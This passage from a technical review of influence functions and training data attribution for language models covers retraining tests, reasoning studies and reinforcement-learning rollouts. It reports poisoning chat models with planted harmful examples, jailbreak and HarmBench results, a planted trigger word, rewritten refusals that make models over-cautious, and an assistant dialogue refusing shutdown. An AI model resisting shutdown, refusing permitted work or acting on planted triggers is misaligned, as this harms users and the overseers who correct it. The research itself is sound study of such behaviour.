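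Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-architecture models with up to 356 million parameters from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They compared three estimators: TrackStar, K-FAC, and GradSim, which multiplies gradients without correcting for curvature. The table gives results for the largest training set, in per cent. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50.

| Phenomenon | Example pair | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, filtered model | Top ten from the filtered-out set: GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
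|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1 | 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0 | 54.0 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Word order after "which" | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7 | 44.5 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0 | 49.9 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

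K-FAC did best on all four phenomena, and GradSim was usually the worst. Between eight and nine of K-FAC's top ten sentences for quantifiers came from the filtered-out set, compared with only three for reflexives. With less training data, the estimators found considerably more of the reflexive sentences.

Some of the misses may be errors in the filters. When Sindlinger and colleagues checked the filter for "which" questions by hand on 100 sentences, its recall and precision were both only 62 per cent. An influential sentence that the filter did not catch would count as a miss. Sindlinger and colleagues also trained each model only once, so chance may have determined which pairs seemed to depend on the missing sentences.

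Removing training sentences was less effective at making models fail on facts than on grammar. Sindlinger and colleagues used a benchmark of 7,731 facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and kept those whose two names occurred together in at least ten training sentences. That left 601 facts for the main corpus and 3,221 for Wikipedia, on which they trained a second model. The models trained on all the data got 113 and 659 of these right. The researchers then removed every sentence that mentioned both names, and sentences that mentioned only one unless that name was very common. After retraining, the models failed on only 52 of the 113 facts and 261 of the 659.

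So for more than half of the known facts, the model still answered correctly after the obvious evidence was removed. A model can still infer a fact from related ones, or pick the right option from a list because it is a common answer. For the facts that did depend on the removed sentences, sentences with both names filled at most 35 per cent of the best estimator's top-ten places on the main corpus and 26 per cent on Wikipedia.

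### What keyword search finds, and what else ranks highly

BM25 is a standard keyword-search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. It does not use the model. Even so, when the filtered-out set was reflexive sentences, all of its top ten results came from that set, and it matched the best estimator on "which" questions. It did worse than the best estimator on the other two phenomena and on facts.

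The perfect score is not very impressive, because the ranking subtracts each training sentence's score on the wrong test sentence from its score on the right one. For keyword search, this cancels out nearly everything except the word "himself", and the filter used such words to pick out reflexive sentences. The same subtraction hurts keyword search on facts because it cancels out everything except the name of the answer, so a sentence that mentions only France scores about as well as one that mentions France and Paris. BM25 improved substantially without the subtraction, which fits with Chang and colleagues' finding that BM25 was better than TrackStar at retrieving texts that state a fact.

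Most of the other sentences that K-FAC ranked highly were still related to the grammar in question. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", since both link a pronoun to the boy. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai and colleagues removed the most influential sentences that no grammatical filter had matched, and accuracy fell more than when they removed as many at random. This is evidence that such sentences matter, so a low recovery rate can mean that an estimator is finding causes the researchers hadn't thought of.

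For facts, it is less clear that the extra sentences are causes. Sindlinger and colleagues found that, in K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of the sentences mentioned only one of the two names and 19 per cent mentioned both. Some sentences in these groups, and some outside them, were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Fragments made up 22 per cent of the total. The researchers attribute this to rescaling gradients to length 1, which gives a name more weight when the sentence contains little else. A few sentences shared only the relation with the query, such as "capital of" with a different country or with none.

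If an estimator responds to what a sentence taught the model, and not just to its resemblance to the query, it should find more of the filtered-out sentences for test pairs that depended on them than for pairs that didn't. It generally did, but the difference was rather small for reflexives and for "which" questions. K-FAC may often have found sentences with "himself" because the query contained "himself", whether or not they had made a difference. Consistent with this, over 96 per cent of the reflexive sentences it found used the same pronoun as the query.

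Someone tracing a real answer with a long chain of thought would also have no single wrong version to subtract. For reflexives and words such as "anymore", the estimators did much worse without the wrong sentence for comparison.

### Planted facts, repetition and decoys

Yu and colleagues used invented facts, which gave them tighter control over the right answers. In one task, Qwen3.5-4B learned new functions that each return a single fixed value. In the other, it learned arbitrary routing rules, such as one that sends stalled vehicles to a queue called Birch. For a fact with N supporting documents, they measured the share of those documents that ranked in the top N.

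The relevant documents were harder to find when many of them stated the same fact. On the function task, with one document per fact, the share was about 90 per cent for TRAK (a method that compresses gradients and corrects them for curvature) and 70 per cent for EK-FAC. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK's share fell below 10 per cent and EK-FAC's fell to 45 per cent. When Yu and colleagues then added decoys that copied the query's wording but described an irrelevant function, TRAK's share dropped to almost zero. On the routing rules, which require the model to apply a condition to a new object, no gradient-based method got above 32 per cent. BM25 did well throughout because the documents shared distinctive words with the queries.

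Yu and colleagues traced the failures to averaging. The standard score averages over every token in a document, but only a few tokens state the fact. For one routing rule, the highest-scoring tokens in a supporting document were the names of items, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With the log-odds loss described in the previous section, the highest-scoring tokens were the words that stated the outcome, and the document ranked 12th.

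The two remedies work best together. In a test on functions with decoys, multiplying plain gradients found 1 per cent of the supporting documents. Scoring each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens raised this to 30 per cent, and the log-odds loss alone raised it to 35 per cent. Using both found all the supporting documents.

These are retrieval results, but Yu and colleagues also tested the new loss by retraining. On an existing benchmark of facts, they removed the documents each method ranked highest, retrained eight times, and measured how far accuracy fell. When they removed the most documents, the new loss increased the fall from 8 to 40 per cent for TRAK. With both changes, the fall grew from 30 to 46 per cent for EK-FAC and from 7 to 23 per cent for plain gradients. So the changes help to find documents that the model's accuracy depends on, not only ones that look relevant. Selecting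 the top tokens made little difference here, perhaps because the evidence was less concentrated. Every answer in their own benchmark was a single token, so it is unclear how much of this applies to worked solutions.

Influence functions did even worse in a test that planted harmful examples in the training data. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models of seven or eight billion parameters (Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3) on ordinary instructions mixed with a small number of harmful examples. The models then gave harmful answers to at least 99 per cent of test prompts, compared with at most 11 per cent after fine-tuning on clean data. Yet at most 3.5 per cent of the examples that influence functions ranked in the top ten were harmful. The figure was between 90 and 98 per cent for LESS, another gradient-based method, and at least 99 per cent for the researchers' own method, RepT, which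 compares the models' internal representations and the gradients of those representations.

A good detector of harmful text would have passed the same test as RepT, because the harmful training examples resembled the harmful queries and the ordinary ones didn't. The result therefore doesn't show that RepT measures causes almost perfectly. Decoys, such as harmful-looking examples with no effect on the model, would make the test more informative. Yu and colleagues did include decoys on the function task, where a simpler method that compares only final-layer representations did badly with or without them. The LESS results show that gradients contained enough information to find the harmful examples, so the near-total failure of influence functions may be due more to one implementation than to the approach.

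### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

Luo and colleagues tested whether giving a training example more weight pushes the output in one direction and giving it less weight pushes it in the other, as influence scores predict. They studied abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. They used EK-FAC to compute influence on the average log-probability of 300 such refusals for OLMo2-1B, Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma3-4B and OLMo2-7B.

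From 64,000 fine-tuning examples, they took the 1,600 with the most positive scores ("helpful") and the 1,600 with the most negative scores ("harmful"). They then retrained each model with one of these sets either deleted or given double weight, keeping the order of the data fixed. If the scores are right, doubling the weight of the helpful examples or deleting the harmful ones should make the model abstain more, and the opposite changes should make it abstain less.

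The predicted effects did not occur reliably in any of the four models. The measured effects were unstable during training, were not consistently larger than those of changing random examples, and were sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. Using other weights or larger or smaller sets did not produce a consistent pattern either.

Luo and colleagues also kept each prompt but replaced its response with a refusal, such as "I cannot independently verify the premises underlying your question", using 80 templates. One of the harmful examples asked whether two pieces of music were similar, and the original response discussed them at length. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions each model then declined to answer.

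| Model | Original data | 1,600 random examples rewritten | Helpful examples rewritten | Harmful examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Rewriting the selected examples always had a larger effect than rewriting random ones, though in Gemma3-4B the harmful set's effect was only slightly larger. The rewriting also made the models somewhat too cautious. In OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77 to 68 per cent when the researchers rewrote the harmful examples. Rewriting responses in the opposite direction, towards compliance, made the models abstain less.

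The results for refusing dangerous requests were similar but less consistent. On HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts, OLMo2-7B originally scored 84.1 per cent for safe behaviour. Doubling the weight of the helpful examples lowered the score to 81.6, and doubling the weight of the harmful ones raised it to 86.3, both the opposite of what the influence scores predict. When the researchers rewrote the responses to comply with the requests, the score fell to 41.6 for the helpful examples, 58.4 for the harmful ones and 63.1 for random ones. On a set of jailbreak prompts, rewriting random examples lowered the score almost as much as rewriting the helpful ones, to 34.6 per cent compared with 33.4, so the choice of examples made little difference there.

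These experiments support using influence scores to choose which training examples to rewrite. On OLMo2-1B, examples chosen using these scores were better to rewrite than those chosen using TRAK, plain gradients or a probe for unanswerable questions. A ranking from OLMo2-1B also generally worked better than random selection on the other three models, which suggests that the ranking reflects something about the examples themselves.

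The experiments don't show that an example with a high score caused the behaviour. Rewriting a response trains the model on something new, so a large effect shows that the prompt is a good place to train the new behaviour, whatever the model had learned from the original response. The sign of the score should separate examples that encourage abstention from those that discourage it, but it made surprisingly little difference. Rewriting worked at both ends of the ranking, and ranking examples by the size of the score alone did nearly as well.

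The failure of deletion and upweighting is harder to explain. The other 62,400 examples may have taught the same behaviour, in which case removing 1,600 would change little even if each had contributed. The scores also estimate effects on the log-probability of particular refusals, while the outcome was another model's judgement of freely written answers. A more direct test would check whether the log-probability of those refusals moved as predicted. If it did, the estimates would be right and the mistake would be treating log-probability as a stand-in for behaviour.

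### Do different methods pick the same examples?

Attribution methods with different assumptions mostly don't pick out the same training examples. Agreement between them would have been some reason to trust them. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods on 35 models, made by fine-tuning seven base models of up to eight billion parameters on five datasets. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from a separate model, or word overlap. For each query, every method scored the same 1,000 documents.

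Methods that used the same kind of information agreed more than methods that didn't, and the rank correlation between gradients and embeddings was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth also used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time, and their predictions were consistently right more than 75 per cent of the time only when both methods used the same kind of information. These patterns varied little between models.

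Plain gradients and Hessian-corrected gradients had almost no rank correlation on average, but each predicted well which of two documents the other ranked higher. Schoenegger and Roth take this to mean that the methods agree on the relative importance of individual documents while disagreeing on the overall ranking. That seems too generous, because one of their correlation measures, Kendall's τ, already measures agreement on pairs. It is the share of pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Their prediction test fits a separate regression for each query, and the regression can reverse the order. Good predictions with an average correlation near zero would then mean that the methods order documents alike for some queries and oppositely for others.

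The same estimator can give different rankings depending on how researchers save computation. Sindlinger and colleagues compared two ways of applying EK-FAC and K-FAC, one that compresses only the query gradients, as Grosse and colleagues did, and one that stores compressed gradients for every training example. On a small set of queries, the two had a rank correlation between 0.20 and 0.75. Leaving out the eigenvalue correction barely changed the ranking. The two ways of compressing gradients still found the right kind of sentence at rates within six percentage points of each other. An influence ranking is therefore better evidence for the kind of document that mattered than for any particular document.

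### Tracing a concept instead of a text

Nearly all of these tests measured influence on the probability of a text. The function f in the formula could instead measure how strongly the model represents a concept internally, as in *Concept Influence* (Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Sindlinger and colleagues report that the usual loss-based score found examples connected with generic concepts in the query, while a score based on the concept itself found examples of the specific trait more directly.

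This could help with reasoning, where the probability of a solution depends on both its arithmetic and its wording. For (7 - 4) * 7, researchers could measure which documents strengthen the internal activity that represents the intermediate result 3. They would first have to find that activity, much as Lindsey and colleagues found activity representing 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and show, by changing it, that the model uses it to reach 21. Otherwise, the scores could correctly identify the documents that strengthen a representation the model doesn't use to get the answer.

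## Which training data do reasoning answers depend on?

The main question about reasoning is whether a model that solves a problem relies on texts containing the answer or on texts that show how to solve such problems. Influence rankings suit this question because it concerns kinds of documents rather than individual ones.

### Early evidence from pretrained models

For most of their 2023 experiments, Grosse and colleagues scanned at least ten million training sequences. An influence score of 1 would mean that adding another copy of a sequence makes the whole completion about 2.7 times as likely. For the eight queries they plotted for their 52B model, no sequence scored above 1, and few scored above 0.1. Influence was unevenly spread, with the top 1 per cent of sequences supplying between 12 and 52 per cent of the positive influence on the 22B model, depending on the query. But 1 per cent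 of a scan that size is still many thousands of sequences, so these completions didn't come from just a handful.

To check whether the method could spot copied text, the researchers used famous passages such as the Gettysburg Address as queries. The top sequences always contained the passage itself.

Influential sequences also became more abstract as the models grew. One query was a word problem about Natalia, who sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. For the 810-million-parameter model, an influential sequence was a legal text about the clips that secure a lift. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a solution to a trigonometry problem, and the second was a calculation of the average number of friends in a group.

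Another query was a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. The small model's top 20 sequences shared short strings of words with the dialogue but had little to do with its meaning. The large model's top 20 included a science-fiction scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues concluded that such role-playing comes from imitation, not sophisticated planning. But the refusal came from a fine-tuned assistant larger than any of the models they analysed, so the scores can't explain why the assistant gave that response instead of another.

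They also found that word order mattered a great deal. For the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", influential sequences mentioned the office before the name. When they wrote sequences with the key phrases reversed, the influence fell to nearly zero. If arithmetic works the same way, a text that puts 3 before 7 - 4 would do little to help a model continue "7 - 4 =". This makes it harder to say what a model has learned from a text, since a person would learn the same fact from either version.

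### Retrieval or procedure?

To answer this question, Ruis and colleagues sampled five million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, from the pretraining data that Command R 7B and 35B share. For each model, they ranked all the documents by influence on its answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The 7B model's reasoning questions were two-step sums and slopes of lines through two points. They gave the 35B model the same slope questions, plus linear equations such as 5x + 21 = 91. They chose tasks that the model got right at least 80 per cent of the time. They scored influence on the entire written solution and divided each score by the solution's information content to make long and short solutions comparable.

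The researchers then looked for the answers in the 500 highest-ranked documents for each question, the top 0.01 per cent. They searched for keywords, asked a larger model to find the answers, and checked the hits by hand. They found the answers to 55 per cent of the factual questions for the 7B model and 30 per cent for the 35B. For the question about the world's tallest mountain, documents naming Everest ranked first, fourth, sixth and seventh. For reasoning questions, the rates were 7.4 per cent for the 7B model and zero for the 35B. The 7.4 per cent corresponds to two questions, although two out of 40 would be 5 per cent. For both questions, the two steps of the solution came from separate documents.

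Documents that show how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation, ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions on the 7B model and for all 20 on the 35B model. One was a JavaScript function that computes (y2 - y1) / (x2 - x1), and another was a multiple-choice question about the formula.

The same documents also tended to influence answers to different problems of the same type. Ruis and colleagues correlated the five million scores for each pair of questions. On the 7B model, the average correlation was 0.32 between two slope questions and 0.06 between two factual questions. To rule out a shared topic as the cause, they wrote control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" The scores for this control question had an average correlation of 0.05 with those for the real slope questions.

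Some unrelated questions also correlate, so for each group they found the highest correlation between its questions and questions of another kind, then counted how many pairs within the group had a higher correlation.

| Model | Type of question | Pairs above the highest outside correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | Two-step arithmetic | 84 of 190 |
| 7B | Slopes | 120 of 190 |
| 35B | Slopes | 138 of 190 |
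| 35B | Linear equations | 34 of 190 |
| 7B | Facts | 5 of 780 |
| 35B | Facts | 0 of 780 |

Linear equations are the exception among the reasoning tasks. Their average correlation was 0.16, not much above the 0.10 for the 35B model's control questions, and Ruis and colleagues attribute it mainly to superficial similarity.

From these results they infer that the models reason by applying procedures and not by retrieving answers. The argument goes roughly like this:

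1. If a model retrieved its solutions, documents containing the answers to the steps would rank highly, as they do for facts.
2. Such documents are in the sample, but they mostly don't rank highly.
3. A document that helps with one problem tends to help with others that use different numbers, so its contribution can't be a particular answer.
4. The control questions don't show this pattern, so superficial similarity doesn't explain it.
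5. Many of the top documents demonstrate the relevant method.
6. So the models learned the method from documents like these and apply it to new numbers.

### How well does the argument hold up?

There is good evidence that the answers to the 7B model's arithmetic questions were available but not influential. In a random part of the sample, the researchers found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 questions in documents outside the 500 most influential. For one question, the full answer was spread over two documents, which ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st in influence out of five million.

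The evidence for this claim is much weaker for the 35B model. The researchers found only seven documents that answered any step of its reasoning questions, and four of the seven ranked in the top 0.02 per cent. They didn't search the whole sample, so there may be more. But a rate of zero is weak evidence if the sample contained very few such documents. The rate also depends on the cutoff. A document containing 5 + 4 = 9 ranked 2,140th for the question (5 + 4) * 2, which counts as a miss even though it is in the top 0.05 per cent.

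These rankings could easily miss the retrieval of answers that appear in many documents. Sums like 5 + 4 = 9 must occur in an enormous number of texts, so a model could have memorised them without any single text having much influence, because removing one may change nothing. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, uses a memorised table for the last digits of a sum. The Everest example counts somewhat against this explanation, because Everest's height is also a common fact and documents stating it still ranked highest. But small sums are probably far more common than Everest's height, and the study doesn't compare facts and sums that occur equally often.

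Ruis and colleagues stress that the correlations are highly significant, but with five million documents, a correlation of about 0.0025 would reach the significance level they report. The size of the correlations is more informative, though it depends partly on layout. Two slope solutions by the 35B model that were identical apart from the numbers had a correlation of 0.89. Two by the 7B model that used the same formula and reached the same answer, but had different line breaks, had a correlation of 0.55.

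The control questions match the real ones in topic, but their completions are mostly short and contain no worked steps, so they can't be used to tell how much of this correlation comes from layout. A closer control would be the same worked solution with wrong numbers. If the scores for those solutions correlated just as strongly, the influential documents would be contributing the form of a solution rather than the ability to calculate.

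Many of the slope solutions write out the formula "Slope = (change in y) / (change in x)". Training on a document that states the formula will make that line more likely, whether or not it helps with the subtraction that follows. Recalling a formula is arguably also retrieval. Ruis and colleagues remark that the numbers in a solution seem to have little effect on the correlations, and suggest that the attention layers might determine those numbers. Their scores, like those of Grosse and colleagues, leave out the attention weights. The rankings are therefore probably better evidence of how the models select which steps to write than of how they carry them out.

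Individual documents had less influence per unit of information on reasoning than on facts, and that influence varied less between questions. One would expect both results if reasoning drew on a broad range of texts. On the 35B model, however, the top documents held a slightly larger share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts, the opposite of what one would expect in that case. The researchers think this may be noise, since the top document for the most extreme case had nothing to do with the question.

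Code was also strongly overrepresented among the influential documents. StackExchange texts were 50 to 62 times as common among the 50 most influential documents for reasoning questions as in the training data. But code was just as overrepresented among the documents that made the solutions less likely, and it was overrepresented for the control questions too, so its overrepresentation alone does not show that code teaches models to reason.

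### What the study left out

Ruis and colleagues searched only a sample of the training data, and they take seriously the objection that the models may rely on rare documents the sample missed. In that case, the reasoning rankings would only compare unimportant documents with each other. The researchers reply that the top documents are clearly relevant, that the sample contained the answers to many steps but those answers weren't influential, and that the correlations appear for reasoning questions but mostly not for the controls. They also find it implausible that a model would need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers.

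The last reply seems the strongest, at least for the 7B model's arithmetic. Relevance is weaker evidence, because rare documents with the exact answers could exist alongside common ones that explain the method. The sample also limits conclusions about slopes. Finding the slope through (93, 28) and (74, 47), for example, requires computing 74 - 93 and 47 - 28, and the researchers found hardly any documents containing steps like these.

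They leave out the fine-tuning data, arguing that fine-tuning mainly enhances abilities a model already has. This is reasonable for tracing where the ability to subtract came from, but less so for explaining the written solution. Fine-tuning may well have taught the models to set out their work in numbered steps, and the scores cover the solution's full text.

The main evidence that influence scores identify examples that affect a model's answers comes from retraining on different data. Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B model on 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark that includes some counting and subtraction. They then removed the 2,000 most influential examples and retrained five times. Average accuracy was 38 per cent, compared with 57 per cent after removing 2,000 at random and 43 per cent after removing 2,000 chosen by plain gradients. On RACE, a multiple-choice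 reading test, removing the 2,500 most influential of 10,000 examples left accuracy at 74 per cent, compared with 81 per cent after random removal. The removals affected accuracy, not just probability, but the answers were only a few words or a single letter, and the removed examples came from fine-tuning. Nobody retrained Command R without the slope documents in its pretraining data to test whether it could still calculate a slope.

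It is also unclear how far the rankings generalise between models. The two Command R models were trained on the same data, but on the 36 questions they shared, the average correlation between their scores was 0.02. Even when both gave the same answer about the capital of Belgium, the correlation was only 0.19. Ruis and colleagues take this to mean that the larger model relies on very different documents from the smaller one. Errors in the approximation could also contribute to the low correlations, though they can't be purely random, since scores for similar questions agree well within each model.

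There is good evidence that Command R 7B didn't need to have seen (7 - 4) * 7 in training to solve it. We can't tell from training documents whether it solved the problem by executing a general procedure, because that is a question about the model's computation.

### Long chains of thought

Command R's solutions were a few lines long, but reasoning models can write chains of thought thousands of tokens long. In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) studied how a model learns from such text. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Bespoke-Stratos-17k, a set of mathematics and coding problems with chains of thought written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They then used EK-FAC to score each fine-tuning example's influence on the average log-probability of the solutions to 100 problems that the model had answered correctly.

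Mathematics and coding examples each had the most influence on their own subject, but also helped with the other. Hard mathematics problems had more influence than easy ones on both subjects. Hard coding problems helped more than easy ones with mathematics, but less with coding. Kou and colleagues suggest that easy coding problems teach clear structure and syntax, while mathematics problems teach logic.

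To test this, they replaced easy mathematics problems with hard ones and hard coding problems with easy ones, keeping the total at 17,000, and fine-tuned again. On AIME24, a set of high-school competition problems, accuracy rose from 10 to 20 per cent for the 7B model and from 20 to 23 per cent for a 14B version. They also tried the reverse swap. Because AIME has only 30 problems a year, the table gives the number solved for AIME and percentages in the other two columns.

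| Model | Training data | AIME24 | AIME25 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Original | 3 | 2 | 77.2 | 33.8 |
| 7B | Harder maths, easier code | 6 | 5 | 78.2 | 35.3 |
| 7B | Easier maths, harder code | 4 | 3 | 76.4 | 30.0 |
| 14B | Original | 6 | 4 | 84.4 | 45.3 |
| 14B | Harder maths, easier code | 7 | 7 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
| 14B | Easier maths, harder code | 6 | 7 | 83.0 | 43.8 |

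Doubling the AIME24 score therefore meant solving three more problems. If two models each had a 15 per cent chance of solving each problem, their scores would differ by three or more roughly a third of the time. The results of the reverse swap fit the theory less well. Kou and colleagues say it gave the worst results, which is true of MATH500 and LiveCodeBench, but on AIME it did better than the original data in three of the four comparisons and equally well in the fourth. Perhaps the new problems, which came from a larger dataset, were better, or perhaps the differences are noise. The clearest result is that the reverse swap made coding worse.

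Even a convincing result would have tested a trend across groups of examples, not the scores of individual ones. Someone might also have recommended harder mathematics problems without computing influence scores, as the makers of earlier datasets did. The individual scores don't look very stable. In an experiment with Llama3-8B, Kou and colleagues ranked training examples using 50 solved problems instead of 100. The new ranking had a correlation with the original of 0.70 for mathematics and 0.60 for code. With ten problems, the correlation was about 0.5 for both. An individual example's rank could still change a lot at these levels of correlation, although Kou and colleagues call the results robust.

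Kou and colleagues' test of individual sentences is closer to a test of the scores. They removed sentences from a chain of thought and measured how much the example's influence fell. In the example they show, it fell most when they removed sentences in which the writer looks for another approach after reaching the right answer. Other researchers had regarded this as wasteful overthinking. Kou and colleagues used GPT-4o to cut all such passages from the training data, then fine-tuned the 7B model again. Accuracy fell from 77.2 to 73.8 per cent on MATH500, a difference of 17 problems, and from 33.8 to 32.0 per cent on LiveCodeBench.

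This result matched what the scores predicted and contradicted a common view, so it is more impressive than the difficulty swap. However, cutting these passages also made the training texts shorter. The experiment would have been more informative if the researchers had also tried cutting the same amount of other text, such as passages where the writer checks a result, which had less influence in their example.

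The most influential tokens in mathematical chains of thought were mostly connecting words such as "Wait", "However" and "Therefore". In code, they were headings, code-block markers, and syntax such as function definitions. Opening words like "Okay, so I" also scored highly in many examples. Kou and colleagues think these words help start and steer the reasoning. But the scores measure how much the model gains from learning to write a token, so they don't show what the token does once written. "Wait" could rank highly because it leads the model to reconsider, or because it is characteristic of DeepSeek-R1's style and appears often in the query solutions.

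### Using the scores to choose reasoning data

If influence scores identify which training examples help a model reason better, removing the worst ones should improve its reasoning. Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*, using LIMO, a small set of hard mathematics problems with carefully chosen solutions. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on LIMO and compared its answers on MATH500 before and after. The model got some problems right for the first time and got others wrong that it had previously solved. They scored each training example's influence on both groups of answers, then removed the 10 per cent that contributed least to the new correct answers and most to the new mistakes.

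Choosing queries this way is better than using all correct answers because it focuses on what fine-tuning changed. Many problems that a fine-tuned model solves were already solvable before fine-tuning, so their solutions provide little evidence of what the new data contributed.

Pruning by influence improved accuracy modestly. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the model trained on the pruned data scored 81.1 per cent, compared with 77.2 for the full dataset. But removing 10 per cent of the examples at random gave 78.4, and keeping examples of medium difficulty for the model gave 80.5. On OlympiadBench, pruning by influence raised accuracy from 6.9 to 8.8 per cent, but random pruning reached 8.7. The gains from random pruning are surprisingly large, which suggests that much of the variation comes from the training runs themselves. Humane and colleagues ran each setting only once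 and chose which checkpoint to evaluate by its accuracy on MATH500.

They then used the same selection to fine-tune Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and no pruning method consistently did better than the others. This could mean that an example's value depends on what a model has already learned, or equally that there was little to transfer. In the rewriting experiments with refusals, rankings from one model generally carried over to others, so a failure to transfer isn't inevitable.

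### Following influence through several stages of training

Each of these studies examines data from one stage of training, but the model's answers depend on every stage. Kou and colleagues can't tell how much pretraining had already contributed to Qwen2.5's answers. Ruis and colleagues combined two stages in a sense, taking the query gradients from fine-tuned models and the document gradients from the base models. They assumed that fine-tuning preserves any weight change due to a pretraining document, but later training can shrink such a change. SOURCE can allow for this, although it has been tested only on models up to GPT-2.

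Reasoning models add a further difficulty because developers usually also train them with reinforcement learning. The model writes several attempts at a problem, called rollouts, and each receives a reward based, for instance, on whether its final answer is correct. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The model therefore trains on its own writing at this stage, so removing one rollout changes both the weights and what the model writes next.

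Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, extended unrolled differentiation to cover both effects. Let Δ be the shift in the weights that results from giving one sample slightly less weight. In ordinary training, each later step multiplies Δ by (I − ηH). In reinforcement learning, a step in a later round of data collection turns it into

(I − ηH)Δ + BΔ₀

where Δ₀ is the shift at the start of that round, when the model produced the data, and B describes how a change in the model alters the data and therefore the update. In one of their examples, a spacecraft-landing game, some samples looked harmful if one considered only the next update but turned out to be helpful in the long run.

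Liu and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots by removing sets of samples, retraining with fresh data and computing the linear datamodeling score. The scores were 0.19 and 0.22, which are low but higher than TracIn's 0.06 and 0.14. Leaving out the term with B made almost no difference. If the same were true for language models, researchers could treat the rollouts as a fixed dataset. But neither robot involved a language model, and the test covered only two consecutive rounds, which gives changes in the data little time to build up.

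The best test on a language model so far is discouraging. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". Nautiyal introduced the association with a few supervised examples, then gave extra reward to some early rollouts that contained QZXBT. In a closely matched earlier setup, removing the boosted rollouts and retraining reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing random ones had no effect, which indicates that the boosted rollouts helped cause the behaviour.

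About 40 per cent of the rollouts that the attribution methods ranked highest were boosted ones, over four times the rate expected by chance. But ranking by gradient size alone, without any reference to QZXBT, did about as well, and it beat every targeted method in two of the three training runs. This happened because the training algorithm, GRPO, compares each rollout's reward with those of other attempts at the same prompt. If all the attempts get the same reward, the gradient is zero. The planted bonus made the rewards differ, which made the gradients larger. The methods had therefore found the steps at which the model was learning something, rather than the rollouts that taught it this behaviour.

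Nautiyal then scored individual rollouts and corrected for how fluent they were. The results changed from one training run to the next. In one run, a targeted method ranked a rollout with QZXBT above one without it 62 per cent of the time, but only 53 per cent on a new set of rollouts from the same model. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The only consistent finding was that the gradient of the QZXBT token itself pointed in the expected direction in all three runs. In a whole response, the rest of the text masked this signal. A chain of thought is much longer, and nobody knows in advance which of its tokens to look at.

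Training on chosen groups of examples avoids these problems but gives less detail. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used this approach to study how reinforcement learning improves the recall of facts. Facts that the model had almost never recalled beforehand made up about 18 per cent of the training data, but training on them alone produced about 83 per cent of the improvement. The model occasionally produced the right answer by chance, and training then made that answer more likely. The study deals with direct recall, so whether hard reasoning problems contribute in the same way is unknown. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) instead uses attribution scores to filter rollouts while a language model trains, though a filter can improve training without identifying what caused any particular behaviour.

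A model's behavior after reinforcement learning may also depend on its pretraining data. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that certain short openings make models reason better even before reinforcement learning, and by more than their longer responses would explain. It proposes that the openings get this effect from associations in the training data, and that reinforcement learning makes the model use them more often. This fits with the high scores that Kou and colleagues found for "Okay, so I". If the proposal is right, the rollouts would explain why a reasoning model starts this way so often, but explaining why it helps would require searching the pretraining data.

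## How is influence divided among layers and tokens?

An influence score for a whole document doesn't show which words mattered or which part of the network they would change. Grosse and colleagues, whose training sequences were each 512 tokens long, therefore divided their scores among layers and tokens. The tokens are those of the training document, not of the prompt. If the 4 in a worksheet gets a large share, that is evidence about what a model can learn from the worksheet. It is no evidence about what the model does with the 4 when someone asks it for (7 - 4) * 7. (Self-influence, which scores the prompt's own tokens, is a separate use of the formula.)

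### The split by layer

Write q for the query gradient, ∇f, and g for the pull of the training document, −∇L. The damped influence score is then qᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹g. Both q and g consist of one piece per layer, but G can contain entries that link weights in different layers. K-FAC and EK-FAC treat the layers as independent and set those entries to zero, so the score becomes a sum over layers ℓ:

score = Σ_ℓ q_ℓᵀ (G_ℓ + λI)⁻¹ g_ℓ

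A layer gets a large share if the document would move its weights in a direction that the query is sensitive to.

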